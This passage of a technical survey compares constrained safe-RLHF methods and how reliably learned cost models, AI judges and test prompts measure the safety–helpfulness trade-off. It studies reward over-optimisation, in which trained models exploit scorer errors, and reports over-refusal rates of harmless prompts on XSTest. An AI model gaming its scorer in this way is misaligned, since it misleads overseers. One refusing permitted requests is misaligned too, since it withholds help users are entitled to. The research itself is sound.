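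The starting models and test prompts may explain more of the difference. Liu and colleagues' helpfulness-only model had an average cost of 12.45, with a standard deviation of 18.6. Because it gave so many very harmful responses, training could lower the average cost a lot before sacrificing much helpfulness. The MoCAN figure is also an estimate for policies restricted to stored responses, and trained models may achieve better trade-offs.

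Only MoCAN's curve has enough data points to show where further safety gains start to require larger losses in helpfulness. Past a safety gain of about 4 points over Alpaca-7B, each additional point of safety means losing more than one point of helpfulness. Constrained DPO's three data points show no such bend, but they are too few to rule one out, and the curve may steepen at costs below −9.5. Because Huang and colleagues measured safety as an improvement over Alpaca-7B, MoCAN's gains alone don't show whether a cost limit of zero falls on the flat or the steep part of its curve.

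## Experiments that demand more than low average harm

Safe RLHF limits only the average cost, so very safe answers to some prompts can offset harmful answers to others. If a model's answers to two prompts have costs of −4 and +2, the average is −1, and the model meets a limit of zero even though one of the two answers is unsafe.

Peng, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization*, call this "safety compensation" and show it in training. They chose prompts on which Alpaca-7B's average cost was already below zero, although nearly half of its answers were unsafe. Because the average was already low, Safe RLHF put little pressure on the model to become safer. Across five random seeds, it still left about a third of each batch of 128 answers unsafe.

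Several groups have tried rules stricter than a limit on average cost. In theory, none can beat exactly optimised average-cost training when safety is measured by average cost. A stricter rule can still do better if safety is measured another way, such as by the share of answers that are unsafe.

### Penalising only positive cost

Peng and colleagues' method, rectified policy optimisation (RePO), ignores how far below zero a safe answer's cost is:

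$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}[R] - \beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) - \lambda\, \mathbb{E}\left[\max(C, 0)\right]$$

In the two-prompt example, the safe answer contributes 0 to the penalty and the unsafe one contributes 2. The average is 1, so training continues to discourage the unsafe answer. In practice, RePO splits each batch by the sign of the cost, then trains on reward alone for the safe answers and on both reward and cost for the unsafe ones.

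This formula is meant to ensure that no answer has a positive cost. Here $\lambda$ is no longer a shadow price. It rises whenever a batch contains an unsafe answer and never falls, so Peng and colleagues cap it at 15 for Alpaca-7B and 80 for Llama-3.2-3B. If some unsafe answers persist, the cap eventually determines how strict the method is.

The earlier three-response example shows what RePO could gain. With $\beta = 1$ and $\lambda = 1$, the best RePO policy gives the dangerous answer 24% of the time, refuses 9% of the time and has an average reward of 1.06. A policy trained on average cost matches that 24% at a weight of about 0.63, but it refuses 15% of the time and its average reward is only 0.94. It loses helpfulness because it keeps reducing cost even among answers that are already safe. As $\lambda$ grows, the RePO policy approaches SafeDPO's ideal policy, which never gives an unsafe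 answer.

Peng and colleagues used Beaver-v1's reward and cost models for both training and scoring. GPT-4o also rated answers to about 500 prompts, 100 of them from the PKU-SafeRLHF test set and the rest from four other collections of risky requests.

| Starting model | Method | Change in reward | Average cost | Safe, by cost model | Safe, by GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-7B | None | – | 6.24 | 44.0% | 23.7% |
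| | Safe RLHF | −0.71 | −12.50 | 90.6% | 51.2% |
| | SACPO | −0.19 | −8.32 | 80.7% | 59.5% |
| | RePO | +1.01 | −13.85 | 96.1% | 72.0% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | None | – | 7.51 | 41.6% | 22.0% |
| | Safe RLHF | −1.20 | −6.92 | 76.7% | 45.9% |
| | SACPO | +2.90 | 4.12 | 53.7% | 25.0% |
| | RePO | +0.16 | −12.43 | 91.5% | 68.6% |

The Safe RLHF rows show the averaging problem again. The Llama model's average cost is almost 7 points below the limit of zero, but 23% of its answers have a positive cost.

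RePO beats Safe RLHF in every column for both starting models, including average cost, which Safe RLHF constrains. This may not mean that RePO has a better frontier, because the Safe RLHF baselines were far from the best that an average limit allows. With costs of −12.50 and −6.92, both had room to become more helpful without breaking their limit.

For Alpaca-7B, Peng and colleagues used the published Beaver-v1 and SACPO models without retuning either method. They trained the Llama baselines themselves, but kept Safe RLHF's $\lambda$ between 1 and 80. Because $\lambda$ could not fall below 1 however far the cost dropped, training kept sacrificing helpfulness for safety that the limit didn't require. The Safe RLHF run also used less than half RePO's learning rate. The SACPO run reused settings that SACPO's developers had chosen for Alpaca-7B, and the resulting model missed the limit. It is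 more helpful than RePO's model but much less safe, so both could lie on the same frontier.

GPT-4o's direct comparisons also suggest that RePO's advantage depends on the baseline. On the 100 PKU-SafeRLHF prompts, RePO beat Beaver-v1 by 63 to 18, with the rest tied. Against the Llama version of Safe RLHF, it tied 42 to 42 on those prompts but won on the other four collections. A fairer test would train Safe RLHF at several lower limits and compare rewards at the same share of unsafe answers.

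RePO's rule also applies only to the cost model's scores. GPT-4o judged 49% of the RePO models' answers safe on prompts about physical dangers, such as a request for a reason to hold soda in your mouth for an hour to remove plaque. If the cost model misses a danger, a model whose answers all score below zero could still give dangerous advice.

### A limit that holds with a chosen probability

A developer estimates average cost from a sample of prompts, so a model that meets the limit on that sample may exceed it on others. Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues designed High-Confidence Safe RLHF (HC-RLHF) to keep the probability of returning a model whose true average cost exceeds the limit at or below $\delta$, which they set to 0.1 (*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, 2025).

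The method first trains a candidate model under a deliberately pessimistic constraint:

$$\hat{\mathbb{E}}[C] + K\,\hat{S}[C] \le d$$

Here $\hat{S}[C]$ is the standard deviation of the costs, and $K$ depends on $\delta$ and the sample sizes. The method then runs a safety test on the candidate, using held-out prompts to calculate an upper confidence bound on the average cost. If the bound is above the limit, the method returns "No Solution Found" instead of a model.

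The safety test does little about the averaging problem. Suppose half of a model's answers have a cost of −4 and half have a cost of +2. With 4,000 test prompts, the confidence margin is only about 0.06, so the upper bound is about −0.94 and the model passes the test when the limit is zero. The constraint used in training is much stricter. With 128 responses per step, which the reported hardware and batch sizes imply, $K$ is about 0.5 and the left side of the constraint is about +0.5, so training would keep lowering the cost. But the standard deviation also rises when safe answers become unusually safe, so this margin doesn't target harmful answers specifically.

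Chittepu and colleagues ran HC-RLHF 30 times on Qwen2-1.5B, with 1,000 training prompts per run. Every model passed the safety test and met the limit on a larger held-out dataset. Zero failures in 30 runs is consistent with a true failure rate of up to about 10%, so the result fits the promised guarantee. They also trained Llama-3.2-3B once at each of five limits, using 72,000 training samples. HC-RLHF met all five. Safe RLHF met limits of 0, −4 and −7 but missed −9 and −12, so the extra caution made a difference only at the strictest limits.

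A more basic problem is that the guarantee's zero point has no fixed meaning. Chittepu and colleagues trained their cost model on comparisons alone, without the safe/unsafe labels that anchor zero in Safe RLHF, so an arbitrary shift in the scores could make a passing model fail. The method therefore controls the average of a learned score whose threshold may not match what people consider safe. The guarantee also assumes that users' prompts come from the same distribution as the test prompts, which attackers can easily violate.

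HC-RLHF did not seem to lose helpfulness. In GPT-4o-mini's comparisons on 100 prompts, the Llama version beat Safe RLHF by 55 to 30 on helpfulness and by 46 to 29 on harmlessness, with the rest tied. Results with Qwen2.5-3B were similar. The helpfulness lead is fairly clear for a sample of this size, but the harmlessness lead is borderline.

Tightening a constraint cannot by itself improve the best achievable objective, so the gain in helpfulness probably has another cause, possibly the optimiser. HC-RLHF used a simpler policy-gradient method that compares two responses to the same prompt, while the published Safe RLHF method uses PPO. Chittepu and colleagues largely kept the hyperparameters from the Safe RLHF paper, which its developers had chosen for a 7-billion-parameter model. Running the new optimiser with the old constraint would show how much of the gain comes from the constraint.

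### Constraining the whole distribution

RAD (risk-sensitive alignment via dominance) compares the trained model's costs with the reference model's, from the safest answers to the most harmful. Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation*, base it on first-order stochastic dominance. The trained model's cost distribution is better in this sense if, for every cost level, the model exceeds that level no more often than the reference model does. Equivalently, each quantile of its costs is at or below the reference model's. If $Q(q)$ is the cost at quantile $q$, RAD requires

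$$\int_0^1 w(q)\,\max\left(Q_{\mathrm{ref}}(q) - Q_{\pi}(q),\, 0\right) dq \ge \kappa$$

The weighting $w$ sets how much each part of the cost distribution counts. A developer worried about rare disasters can put all the weight on the worst 10% of answers, which is known as CVaR (conditional value at risk). The rule uses only differences between two sets of costs, so the costs don't need a meaningful zero point.

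This formula does not enforce dominance, because it counts the quantiles that improve and ignores those that get worse. Suppose the reference model's two answers cost 0 and +1, and the trained model's cost −4 and +2. With equal weights, the improvement of 4 in the safer half contributes 2 and the deterioration of 1 in the other half contributes 0, so the model meets $\kappa = 2$ even though its worst answer has become more harmful. Chittepu and colleagues recognise that their theoretical guarantee holds only if such reversals vanish, and they report that the reversals typically approach zero near the end of training. If they do vanish, the equally weighted version is equivalent to a limit on average cost.

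The experiments used Qwen2.5-3B with three random seeds. The Safe RLHF baseline was reasonably well matched to RAD. RAD had to improve costs by 10 points, and the reference model's average cost was about zero, so Chittepu and colleagues gave Safe RLHF a limit of −10. Both methods used the same $\beta$, reward model and cost model, but Safe RLHF used PPO and RAD used a different optimiser.

The table shows the results for seven weightings. "Safe" means a cost below the threshold of zero. The last column shows how often GPT-4o-mini rated each model less or more harmful than Safe RLHF on HarmBench, a set of adversarial prompts not used in training.

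| Method | Safe answers | Reward against Safe RLHF | HarmBench: wins–losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe RLHF | 93% | – | – |
| RAD, equal weights | 92% (± 5) | Similar | 38%–40% |
| RAD, 90th percentile only | 88% (± 10) | Lower | 40%–32% |
| RAD, worst 10% (CVaR) | 97% | Lower | 29%–25% |
| RAD, linear | 94% (± 3) | Lower | 34%–29% |
| RAD, Wang | 96% | Similar | 25%–26% |
| RAD, power | 96% (± 1) | Similar | 30%–21% |
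| RAD, exponential | 96% (± 1) | Similar | 28%–20% |

The CVaR version moved along the frontier, giving more safe answers but earning less reward. Its average cost was slightly worse than Safe RLHF's, but the worst part of its cost distribution was better, consistent with the extra weight it puts on that part.

The power and exponential versions are better evidence of an improved frontier. They produced about 3 percentage points more safe answers at similar reward, and they won more often than they lost on HarmBench. The gain is small, and the share of answers counted as safe again depends on a zero point that comparisons alone don't determine. The two weightings that produced fewer safe answers than Safe RLHF also varied widely between seeds, so RAD isn't a reliable improvement for every choice of $w$.

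### A fixed penalty and a different cost model

Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025), in *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, changed both the training rule and the measure of harm. Their rule, like RePO's, applies a penalty only to positive excesses, but it takes the average first:

$$\max_{\pi}\; J_r(\pi) - \lambda \max\left(J_c(\pi) - d,\, 0\right)$$

Pandit and colleagues also add the usual KL penalty. The weight $\lambda$ stays fixed, and the cost penalty switches off when the average cost is within the limit. The two-prompt model, with an average cost of −1, therefore incurs no cost penalty. They acknowledge that they enforce safety on average, and argue that applying a rule to every answer would make training brittle.

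In theory, this rule gives the same frontier as Safe RLHF. If the fixed $\lambda$ is higher than the shadow price $\lambda^*$, breaking the limit isn't worthwhile, so the best policy solves the original constrained problem.

"Certifiable" refers to a theorem that the best policy exceeds the limit by at most $\epsilon$ if $\lambda$ is at least the largest possible reward divided by $\epsilon$. The theorem offers little protection at the settings used. Pandit and colleagues trained with $\lambda = 20$ and a cost model whose scores run from 0 to 1. If rewards could reach 10, the theorem would allow an excess of 0.5, which is half the scale. The theorem also applies only to an exact optimum, and it limits the cost model's average score, so it does not guarantee that people would find the answers harmless.

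It isn't clear when the penalty switches off in practice. The paper lists limits of −0.4 and −0.5, which a score between 0 and 1 can never meet. With those limits, the penalty would always be active and the method would reduce to fixed weighting. Pandit and colleagues may have used the Safe RLHF paper's sign convention, in which case the limits were 0.4 and 0.5.

Pandit and colleagues argue that rankings can mislead Safe RLHF's cost model. With $k$ answers to a prompt there are $k(k-1)/2$ comparisons but only $k$ safety labels, so training the model to rank two safe answers can push the cost of one above zero, the threshold for unsafe. They instead use a safe/unsafe classifier as the cost model, fine-tuned from Llama-2-7B-chat on 2,500 labelled answers.

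They trained all four combinations of the two changes to separate their effects. People then judged one answer from each model to each of the 200 prompts in JailbreakBench, a public test of attempts to get around safety training.

| Cost model | Training rule | Safe | Safe and helpful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe RLHF | Adaptive multiplier | 57.0% | 47.0% |
| Safe RLHF | Fixed penalty | 67.5% | 62.5% |
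| New classifier | Adaptive multiplier | 71.0% | 64.5% |
| New classifier | Fixed penalty | 91.5% | 85.5% |

Each change helped by itself, but together they raised the share of safe answers by 34.5 percentage points, more than the sum of the separate gains. The same pattern appeared on the team's own prompts. The two training rules have the same ideal solution for a given limit, so the fixed penalty probably helped because it changed how training proceeded or because it was effectively stronger.

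The baseline may have been at a disadvantage. In Pandit and colleagues' test on 1,000 labelled answers from the Safe RLHF data, the Safe RLHF cost model classified 422 of 466 safe answers as unsafe, for an overall accuracy of 58%. Dai and colleagues reported between 84% and 96% for their three cost models. A different threshold or way of converting the scores could explain the gap and would also affect the models trained with those scores.

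Human judges also compared the full method with other models on 1,172 prompts. They preferred it to Safe RLHF by 602 to 503 for helpfulness and by 677 to 455 for harmlessness. They also preferred it to SACPO, clearly for helpfulness (695 to 461) but narrowly for harmlessness (554 to 509). The prompts came from the collection that Pandit and colleagues built to expose weaknesses in earlier cost models, so the comparison probably favours their method.

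A stronger penalty brought back the usual trade-off. At $\lambda = 30$, every plotted answer fell in the region that the cost model classifies as safe, but many had low rewards. Pandit and colleagues say that the penalty was suppressing safe and potentially useful answers.

### Applying the trade-off without further training

*Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* describes LARA, a method that leaves the language model frozen and applies the weight on cost when choosing an answer. A developer first finds this weight, $\lambda^*$, from sampled answers, much as Huang and colleagues did before training. For each new prompt, the model writes $N$ candidate answers and the software returns the one with the highest $r - \lambda^* c$, a procedure known as best-of-$N$. Changing the safety limit requires a new $\lambda^*$ but no retraining.

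Experiments on Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen2.5-3B produced the expected curve. Weights below $\lambda^*$ broke the cost limit, and weights above it met the limit but reduced helpfulness more than necessary. Separate reward and cost models from the Peking group scored LARA and trained models on 1,024 BeaverTails test prompts. With the Llama model and $\lambda^* = 0.6$, best-of-$N$ was more helpful than SafeDPO and about as harmless. Raising the weight to 2 lowered helpfulness and added little safety.

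Safe RLHF still had the best trade-off of the methods tested. Training can move the model further than best-of-$N$, which only chooses among answers that the frozen model already writes. LARA can also guide the choice of each token, but the versions that did this received lower helpfulness scores from the reward model than the untouched model did. The theory behind $\lambda^*$ covers complete answers, so it gives no guarantee for these versions.

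GPT-4o-mini's ratings of the best-of-$N$ answers hardly changed with the weight $\lambda$, even when it was zero. The learned scores showed a clear trade-off on the same prompts, so a plot of the GPT ratings alone would have suggested that safety required almost no loss of helpfulness.

LARA also inherits the averaging problem, because its score keeps rising as cost falls, even after an answer is safe. Suppose the cost limit is zero, and one candidate has a reward of 2 and a cost of −1, while another has a reward of 1 and a cost of −4. With $\lambda = 0.6$, LARA picks the less helpful answer, by 3.4 to 2.6. Pandit and colleagues' best-of-$N$ method would pick the more helpful one, because it subtracts a penalty only when an individual answer exceeds the limit.

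They tested that method on 80 prompts, with ten candidate answers for each. A human reviewer found 73 of the answers selected from their trained model both safe and helpful, compared with 44 from Safe RLHF. Slightly more of the Safe RLHF answers were helpful (76 against 73), but far fewer were safe (49 against 76).

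## How far the learned models, judges and prompts can be trusted

The curves so far rest on estimates. A learned scoring model or an AI judge rated each model's answers to prompts that researchers chose. Errors in the ratings or in the choice of prompts can make the loss of helpfulness from added safety look smaller or larger than it is.

### How training inflates a learned score

Collecting enough human ratings to study this problem directly is expensive, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2023), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a "gold-standard" reward model in place of people. They trained a second reward model, the proxy, on comparisons labelled by the gold model, then optimised against the proxy and tracked the gold score. In the usual result, called over-optimisation, the proxy score almost always keeps rising, while the true score rises for a while and then often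 falls (*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, 2023). Larger proxies and more training data reduce over-optimisation.

The same thing can happen to a cost model. A response can get a low cost because it is harmless, or because the cost model underestimates its harm. Training makes both kinds of response more likely. Suppose the learned cost is $\hat{c} = c + e$, where $c$ is the true cost and $e$ is an error unrelated to it. By the covariance rule for ideal policies, the share of a small measured improvement that is real is

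$$\frac{\mathrm{Cov}(c,\hat{c})}{\mathrm{Var}(\hat{c})} = \frac{\mathrm{Var}(c)}{\mathrm{Var}(c)+\mathrm{Var}(e)}$$

with variances taken among responses to the same prompt. This share falls during training if the true differences between responses shrink faster than the errors do. The MoCAN predictions implied a cost variance of about 0.74 at low safety weights and 0.11 at high ones. If errors contributed 0.1 in both cases (an invented figure), 86% of the measured improvement would be real at low weights, but only 9% at high ones. The last few points of safety would then require a much larger loss of helpfulness than the plot suggests.

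Errors in the reward model have a less predictable effect. They make a trained model look more helpful relative to the reference model, which hides some of the loss of helpfulness measured against that baseline. But they also inflate the score of the unconstrained optimum. If that model has been trained past the point where reward tracks real helpfulness, some of the reward given up to the constraint didn't reflect real helpfulness, and the loss measured against the unconstrained optimum looks too large.

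### Safe RLHF under different scorers

A scorer with its own, unrelated errors would not reward a policy for exploiting the training scorer's mistakes. Kim and colleagues show how much this can matter by scoring a Safe RLHF model they had trained with two sets of models. The first set, from Beaver-v1, had nearly the same training data and architecture as the models used to train the policy. The second was the Peking group's unified pair, trained on data from all three Beaver rounds.

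| Model | Helpfulness, Beaver-v1 scorer | Helpfulness, unified scorer | Harmlessness, Beaver-v1 scorer | Harmlessness, unified scorer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0.2 | 0.0 | −1.0 | −0.8 |
| DPO for helpfulness only | 4.9 | 10.0 | −3.5 | −2.2 |
| Safe RLHF | 10.0 | 4.2 | 11.8 | 3.6 |
| SafeDPO | 1.3 | 4.6 | 7.7 | 6.0 |

Harmlessness is the average cost with its sign reversed. Each column has its own scale, so only comparisons within a column are meaningful.

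The Beaver-v1 scorers rate Safe RLHF as more helpful than the model trained for helpfulness alone, but under the unified scorers it keeps only 42% of that model's helpfulness gain over the starting model. The true loss could be larger, because the unified scorers were trained partly on the same first-round data as the Beaver-v1 scorers and may share some of their errors. Safe RLHF and the helpfulness-only model also used different optimisers, so the safety constraint may not explain the whole gap.

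Results also varied between runs. Over three random seeds, Safe RLHF's average reward from the unified model was 0.39 with a standard error of 0.31, while SafeDPO's was 1.04 with a standard error of 0.06.

The MoCAN curve has a similar problem, because Huang and colleagues used Beaver-v1's reward and cost models both to label the training pairs and to score the results. Kim and colleagues retrained MoCAN with the public code and scored it with the unified models. Raising the safety weight from 0.1 to 2 increased the share of safe answers only from 41% to 50% and lowered the average cost by 1.4 points, compared with about 6.4 points over the same range in the original test. The unified cost model has a somewhat narrower scale, but not by enough to explain the difference, because the gap between SafeDPO and the helpfulness-only model is 8.2 points on the unified scale and 11.2 on the Beaver-v1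 scale.

Helpfulness also hardly changed, staying between 6.0 and 6.5 on the unified scale. The reruns may have trained less effectively than the originals. If not, much of MoCAN's curve, including the steep part, reflects quirks of the Beaver-v1 scorers.

Some other methods still show a clear trade-off under the unified scorers. Raising PeCAN's weight from 0.15 to 1 increased the share of safe answers from 48% to 88% but cut helpfulness from 5.4 to 0.9.

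Results from Kim and colleagues' DPO variants suggest that further safety gains reduce helpfulness more as models become safer. The helpfulness-only model scored 10.0 for helpfulness and gave safe answers 39% of the time. A model trained only on comparisons whose preferred answer was safe, with an added safety margin, scored 8.8 and 62%. SafeDPO scored 4.9 and 97% in the same set of tests. Each extra percentage point of safe answers lowered helpfulness by about 0.05 points between the first and second models, and by about 0.11 between the second and third. These are different methods, so the three points only roughly indicate the shape of a frontier.

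### A bound on how far the cost model can mislead

Huang and colleagues proved a limit on how much an inaccurate cost model can weaken the constraint. They measure the cost model's error on pairs of the reference model's responses to the same prompt. For each pair, they subtract the error on one response from the error on the other, and $\varepsilon$ bounds the root mean square of these differences. An error that is the same for every response to a prompt therefore cancels out.

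If the constraint requires an average safety improvement of $b$ over the reference model, the true improvement is, with high probability, at least

$$b - \left(\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}} + \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2} + D_2(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}})}\right)\varepsilon$$

The paper's main text gives the shortfall as proportional to $\varepsilon$. The full constant, which appears in the appendix, also depends on $D_2$, a measure of how far the trained policy has moved from the reference model. Substituting its definition makes the bracket

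$$\frac{1+\sqrt{\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}[w^2]}}{\sqrt{2}}, \qquad w = \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

If the policy is the same as the reference model, $w$ is 1 everywhere and the bracket is about 1.4. If the policy always gives a response that the reference model gives once in 10,000 attempts, the bracket is about 71. The same cost model could then miss the required improvement by 50 times as much.

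The choice of distribution matters because the reference model rarely writes such a response. An error on it therefore barely affects $\varepsilon$, but training can make the response common. Dai and colleagues report high accuracy for their cost models on held-out labels, but this gives only limited assurance that the cost models are accurate on what the trained policy writes. A policy that appears to meet the limit may exceed it, and we would then underestimate how much helpfulness is lost by meeting the limit.

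Under standard assumptions, collecting four times as many comparisons halves $\varepsilon$, but extra samples from the reference model still include few of the responses it rarely generates. Safe RLHF addresses this more directly by labelling the latest model's answers in each round.

### Using constraints to stop in time

In *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*, Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2023) used constraints to limit over-optimisation. They trained GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, to write the next line of everyday conversations. One score measured how closely its wording matched the line a person had written, and the other measured whether the two lines had the same intent, such as asking a question. They used an average of other automatic measures of text quality and diversity as the true objective.

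Training on either score alone, without a KL penalty, first raised the true objective and then lowered it. A score's proxy point is its value when the true objective peaks. Because the two scores are correlated, the best pair of values differed from the two separate proxy points. Finding each point separately and combining them therefore gave worse results than fitting both at once.

Their most successful method keeps the policy as close as possible to the starting model while requiring each score to equal its proxy point:

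$$\min_{\pi}\; D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r_i] = \theta_i \;\text{ for each score } i$$

Over five seeds, the constrained method beat PPO with fixed weights. The team had tuned those weights over ten runs, the same number they used to find the proxy points. Setting the targets 10% lower led to a lower plateau, while raising them 10% pushed the policy into over-optimisation. When the researchers trained both methods for three times as long, the constrained method was more stable. A version that searched for the targets during a single run also did well and used much less total computation.

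Safe RLHF has no equivalent limit on reward, so only the KL penalty and the supervised loss keep the policy from over-optimising the reward. A developer could add a reward target, but finding one requires some access to the true objective, which for a chatbot means regular human ratings. Moskovitz and colleagues used neither human ratings nor a safety cost, so their results don't show how well a reward target would work for harmlessness. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) adapts their method to a reward model built from a language model and uses a gold model to locate the proxy point.

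Other fixes change the scoring model. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* replaces a single reward model with several. *Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF* (2024) attributes overoptimization to unreliable predictions on unfamiliar responses, and looks for the policy that does best against an adversarially chosen reward model. These methods may narrow the gap between learned scores and real quality, but the gap still needs to be checked. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends held-out human judgements, adversarial prompts and safety tests for every final system.

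### Judges agree about safety but not about helpfulness

GPT-4 was not used to train any of these models, so its ratings avoid one kind of circularity. But Kim and colleagues found that its helpfulness ratings can be badly misleading. They had five people rate two answers from each model to each of 100 questions from the PKU-SafeRLHF test set, and compared the results with the automatic scores on the wider test set.

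| Measure | Starting model | Safe RLHF | SafeDPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe answers, unified cost model | 45% | 89% | 97% |
| Safe answers, GPT-4 | 53% | 97% | 100% |
| Safe answers, people | 43% | 93% | 94% |
| Helpfulness, unified reward model (starting model = 0, helpfulness-only DPO = 10) | 0.00 | 4.23 | 4.61 |
| Helpfulness, GPT-4 (scale of 1 to 10) | 4.25 | 7.68 | 8.14 |
| Helpful answers, people | 87% | 50% | 50% |

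All three measures show a large average improvement in safety, and their estimates are fairly close. This suggests that the overall gain is real, although the measures may still disagree on individual answers.

GPT-4 rated the model much more helpful after safety training, while people found far fewer of its answers helpful. A researcher could therefore conclude that safety training improves helpfulness or greatly reduces it, depending on which judge they used.

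GPT-4 tends to rate a harmful answer as unhelpful even when it does exactly what the user asked. When a prompt asked for the best scams for taking people's money, the helpfulness-only model described eight, and GPT-4 rated the answer 1 or 2 for helpfulness, depending on its instructions. SafeDPO's answer advised against scams and suggested legal ways to earn money, and GPT-4 rated it between 8 and 10.

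This bias can reverse the expected order of models. Kim and colleagues tried three sets of judging instructions, including those from the Safe RLHF and MoCAN papers. The model trained only for harmlessness beat the starting model on *helpfulness* for 65–73% of prompts, while the model trained only for helpfulness beat it for 38–59%. These ratings support Du and colleagues' explanation of why they saw no distinct trade-off under GPT-4.

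The human ratings also depend on how helpfulness is defined. Kim and colleagues told their annotators to ignore safety when judging it. If a user asked how to abuse a pet without anyone noticing, annotators were to label advice on hiding the abuse helpful and harmful, and advice on managing frustration unhelpful and harmless. Some of the fall from 87% to 50% therefore comes from losing dangerous details that the developer wanted to remove. According to Kim and colleagues, annotators for the Safe RLHF dataset often labelled answers like the one about frustration both safe and helpful, although that dataset's guidelines told them to disregard morality.

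The wording of the instructions affects win rates even when the judge and the pair of models stay the same. Safe RLHF's helpfulness win rate over the starting model ranged from 68% to 86% across the three sets of instructions. Huang and colleagues also mixed helpfulness into their safety measure, because their safety instructions begin by asking GPT-4-turbo to evaluate "helpfulness and quality".

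The judges' instructions are to disregard length but also to reward depth and completeness. An over-optimised model may pad its answers, and a judge that rates long answers more highly could miss the problem. In a possible example from Huang and colleagues, Beaver-v1's refusal to write a phishing email was about twice as long as the starting model's harmful answer. The refusal repeated its advice to contact the organisation and wrongly claimed that such an email was impossible to create. Comparing answers of similar length would show how much padding affects the ratings.

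Kim and colleagues tried to reduce the judge's safety bias by comparing helpfulness only where both answers were safe. With GPT-5.1 as the judge, SafeDPO beat the helpfulness-only model on 85% of all prompts, but on only 62% of those where both answers were safe. Its win rate against Safe RLHF fell less, from 66% to 60%. The filter removes much of the bias, but it also removes the prompts where one model gave a dangerous answer and the other refused. The filtered comparison can therefore show whether safety training damaged answers that were already safe, but not how much helpfulness was lost by withholding unsafe ones.

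### Harmless requests that look harmful

A test made up only of harmful requests cannot show whether a model refuses harmless ones. A model that refused everything would get a perfect safety score, and if the judge also rated refusals as helpful, the model would seem to have lost no helpfulness. Over-refusal tests use prompts that sound dangerous but are not. XSTest has 250 such prompts, including one about how to kill someone in the video game *Call of Duty*, and 200 unsafe prompts for comparison. OR-Bench does the same on a larger scale.

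Kim and colleagues ran XSTest on several of the models discussed here, with GPT-5.1 as the judge. Over-refusal includes partial refusals.

| Model | Harmless prompts refused | Safe answers to unsafe prompts |
|---|---|---|
| DPO for helpfulness only | 0% | 14.5% |
| DPO for harmlessness only | 4.0% | 81.5% |
| Safe RLHF | 3.2% | 84.5% |
| SACPO | 2.4% | 86.0% |
| P-SACPO | 1.2% | 84.5% |
| SafeDPO | 12.4% | 100% |

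Safe RLHF refused 8 of the 250 harmless prompts, so over-refusal accounted for little of the helpfulness it lost on this test. SafeDPO refused 31 of them, which is 23 more than Safe RLHF, but it also gave 31 fewer unsafe answers. Smaller differences, such as the one between Safe RLHF and P-SACPO, amount to only a few prompts and may be noise.

The PKU-SafeRLHF tests did not reveal these refusals of harmless prompts, and GPT-4 had rated SafeDPO the most helpful model. However, XSTest's harmless prompts are deliberately confusing, so ordinary users would probably see fewer refusals than the table shows.

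SafeDPO's refusals more likely come from the model learning to associate certain words with danger than from its strict constraint. Kim and colleagues attribute them to the constraint, which they think makes the model cautious in borderline cases. But the ideal SafeDPO policy excludes only unsafe answers, so the constraint doesn't require it to refuse a question about a video game. The safety margin used in training may make the problem worse, and running XSTest at several margins would show by how much.

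### Reasoning lost after safety training

The alignment tax, or safety tax, also covers abilities unrelated to harm, such as reasoning. In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025; not the team behind MoCAN) measured it on three 32-billion-parameter reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before answering. They fine-tuned each model on 1,000 harmful questions paired with safer answers, without reinforcement learning or a cost limit. They used two datasets: DirectRefusal, which has a short, fixed chain of thought followed by a refusal, and SafeChain, which has long chains of thought.

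The table shows accuracy on GPQA, a set of PhD-level multiple-choice questions, and the share of harmful answers to BeaverTails questions.

| Model | GPQA: before | DirectRefusal | SafeChain | Harmful answers: before | DirectRefusal | SafeChain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| s1.1-32B | 58.6% | 35.4% | 51.5% | 60.4% | 0.8% | 30.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 55.6% | 40.4% | 54.6% | 50.7% | 6.3% | 42.1% |
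| LIMO-32B | 49.5% | 34.9% | 41.4% | 29.5% | 1.2% | 30.5% |

DirectRefusal nearly eliminated harmful answers but cut s1.1-32B's average accuracy on GPQA and two mathematics tests from 63.4% to 32.5%. That is below the 40.8% scored by the model s1.1-32B was built from, which had no reasoning training. SafeChain lowered the average only to 56.3% but left many more harmful answers.

Some of this loss may not come from making the models safer. LIMO-32B lost 8 points of accuracy after SafeChain training and became no safer, so the fine-tuning itself must have lowered accuracy somewhat. DirectRefusal may also teach a model to think briefly about every question. Fine-tuning the same models on harmless questions with equally short chains of thought would separate this effect from the effect of safety.

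The data's origin may matter too. SafeChain lowered the DeepSeek model's GPQA score by only 1 point, and Huang, Hu and colleagues suspect the drop was small because a related DeepSeek model generated the dataset. An earlier study by SafeChain's developers found improvements on some reasoning tests.

Comparing a model only with its starting point can also understate how much safety training lowers its performance. *SAVeR²* (2026) defines the tax as zero if reasoning performance stays level or improves. Suppose a developer adds reasoning practice to safety training and accuracy rises by 2 points, when the practice alone would have raised it by 5. The reported tax would be zero, even though accuracy is 3 points lower than it would have been without the safety training.

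Researchers have proposed several ways to reduce the loss. *SAVeR²* first teaches the model to reason about safety, then selects training examples of moderate difficulty and applies reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) describes other approaches, such as filtering the safety data for quality or freezing the parameters most important for reasoning.

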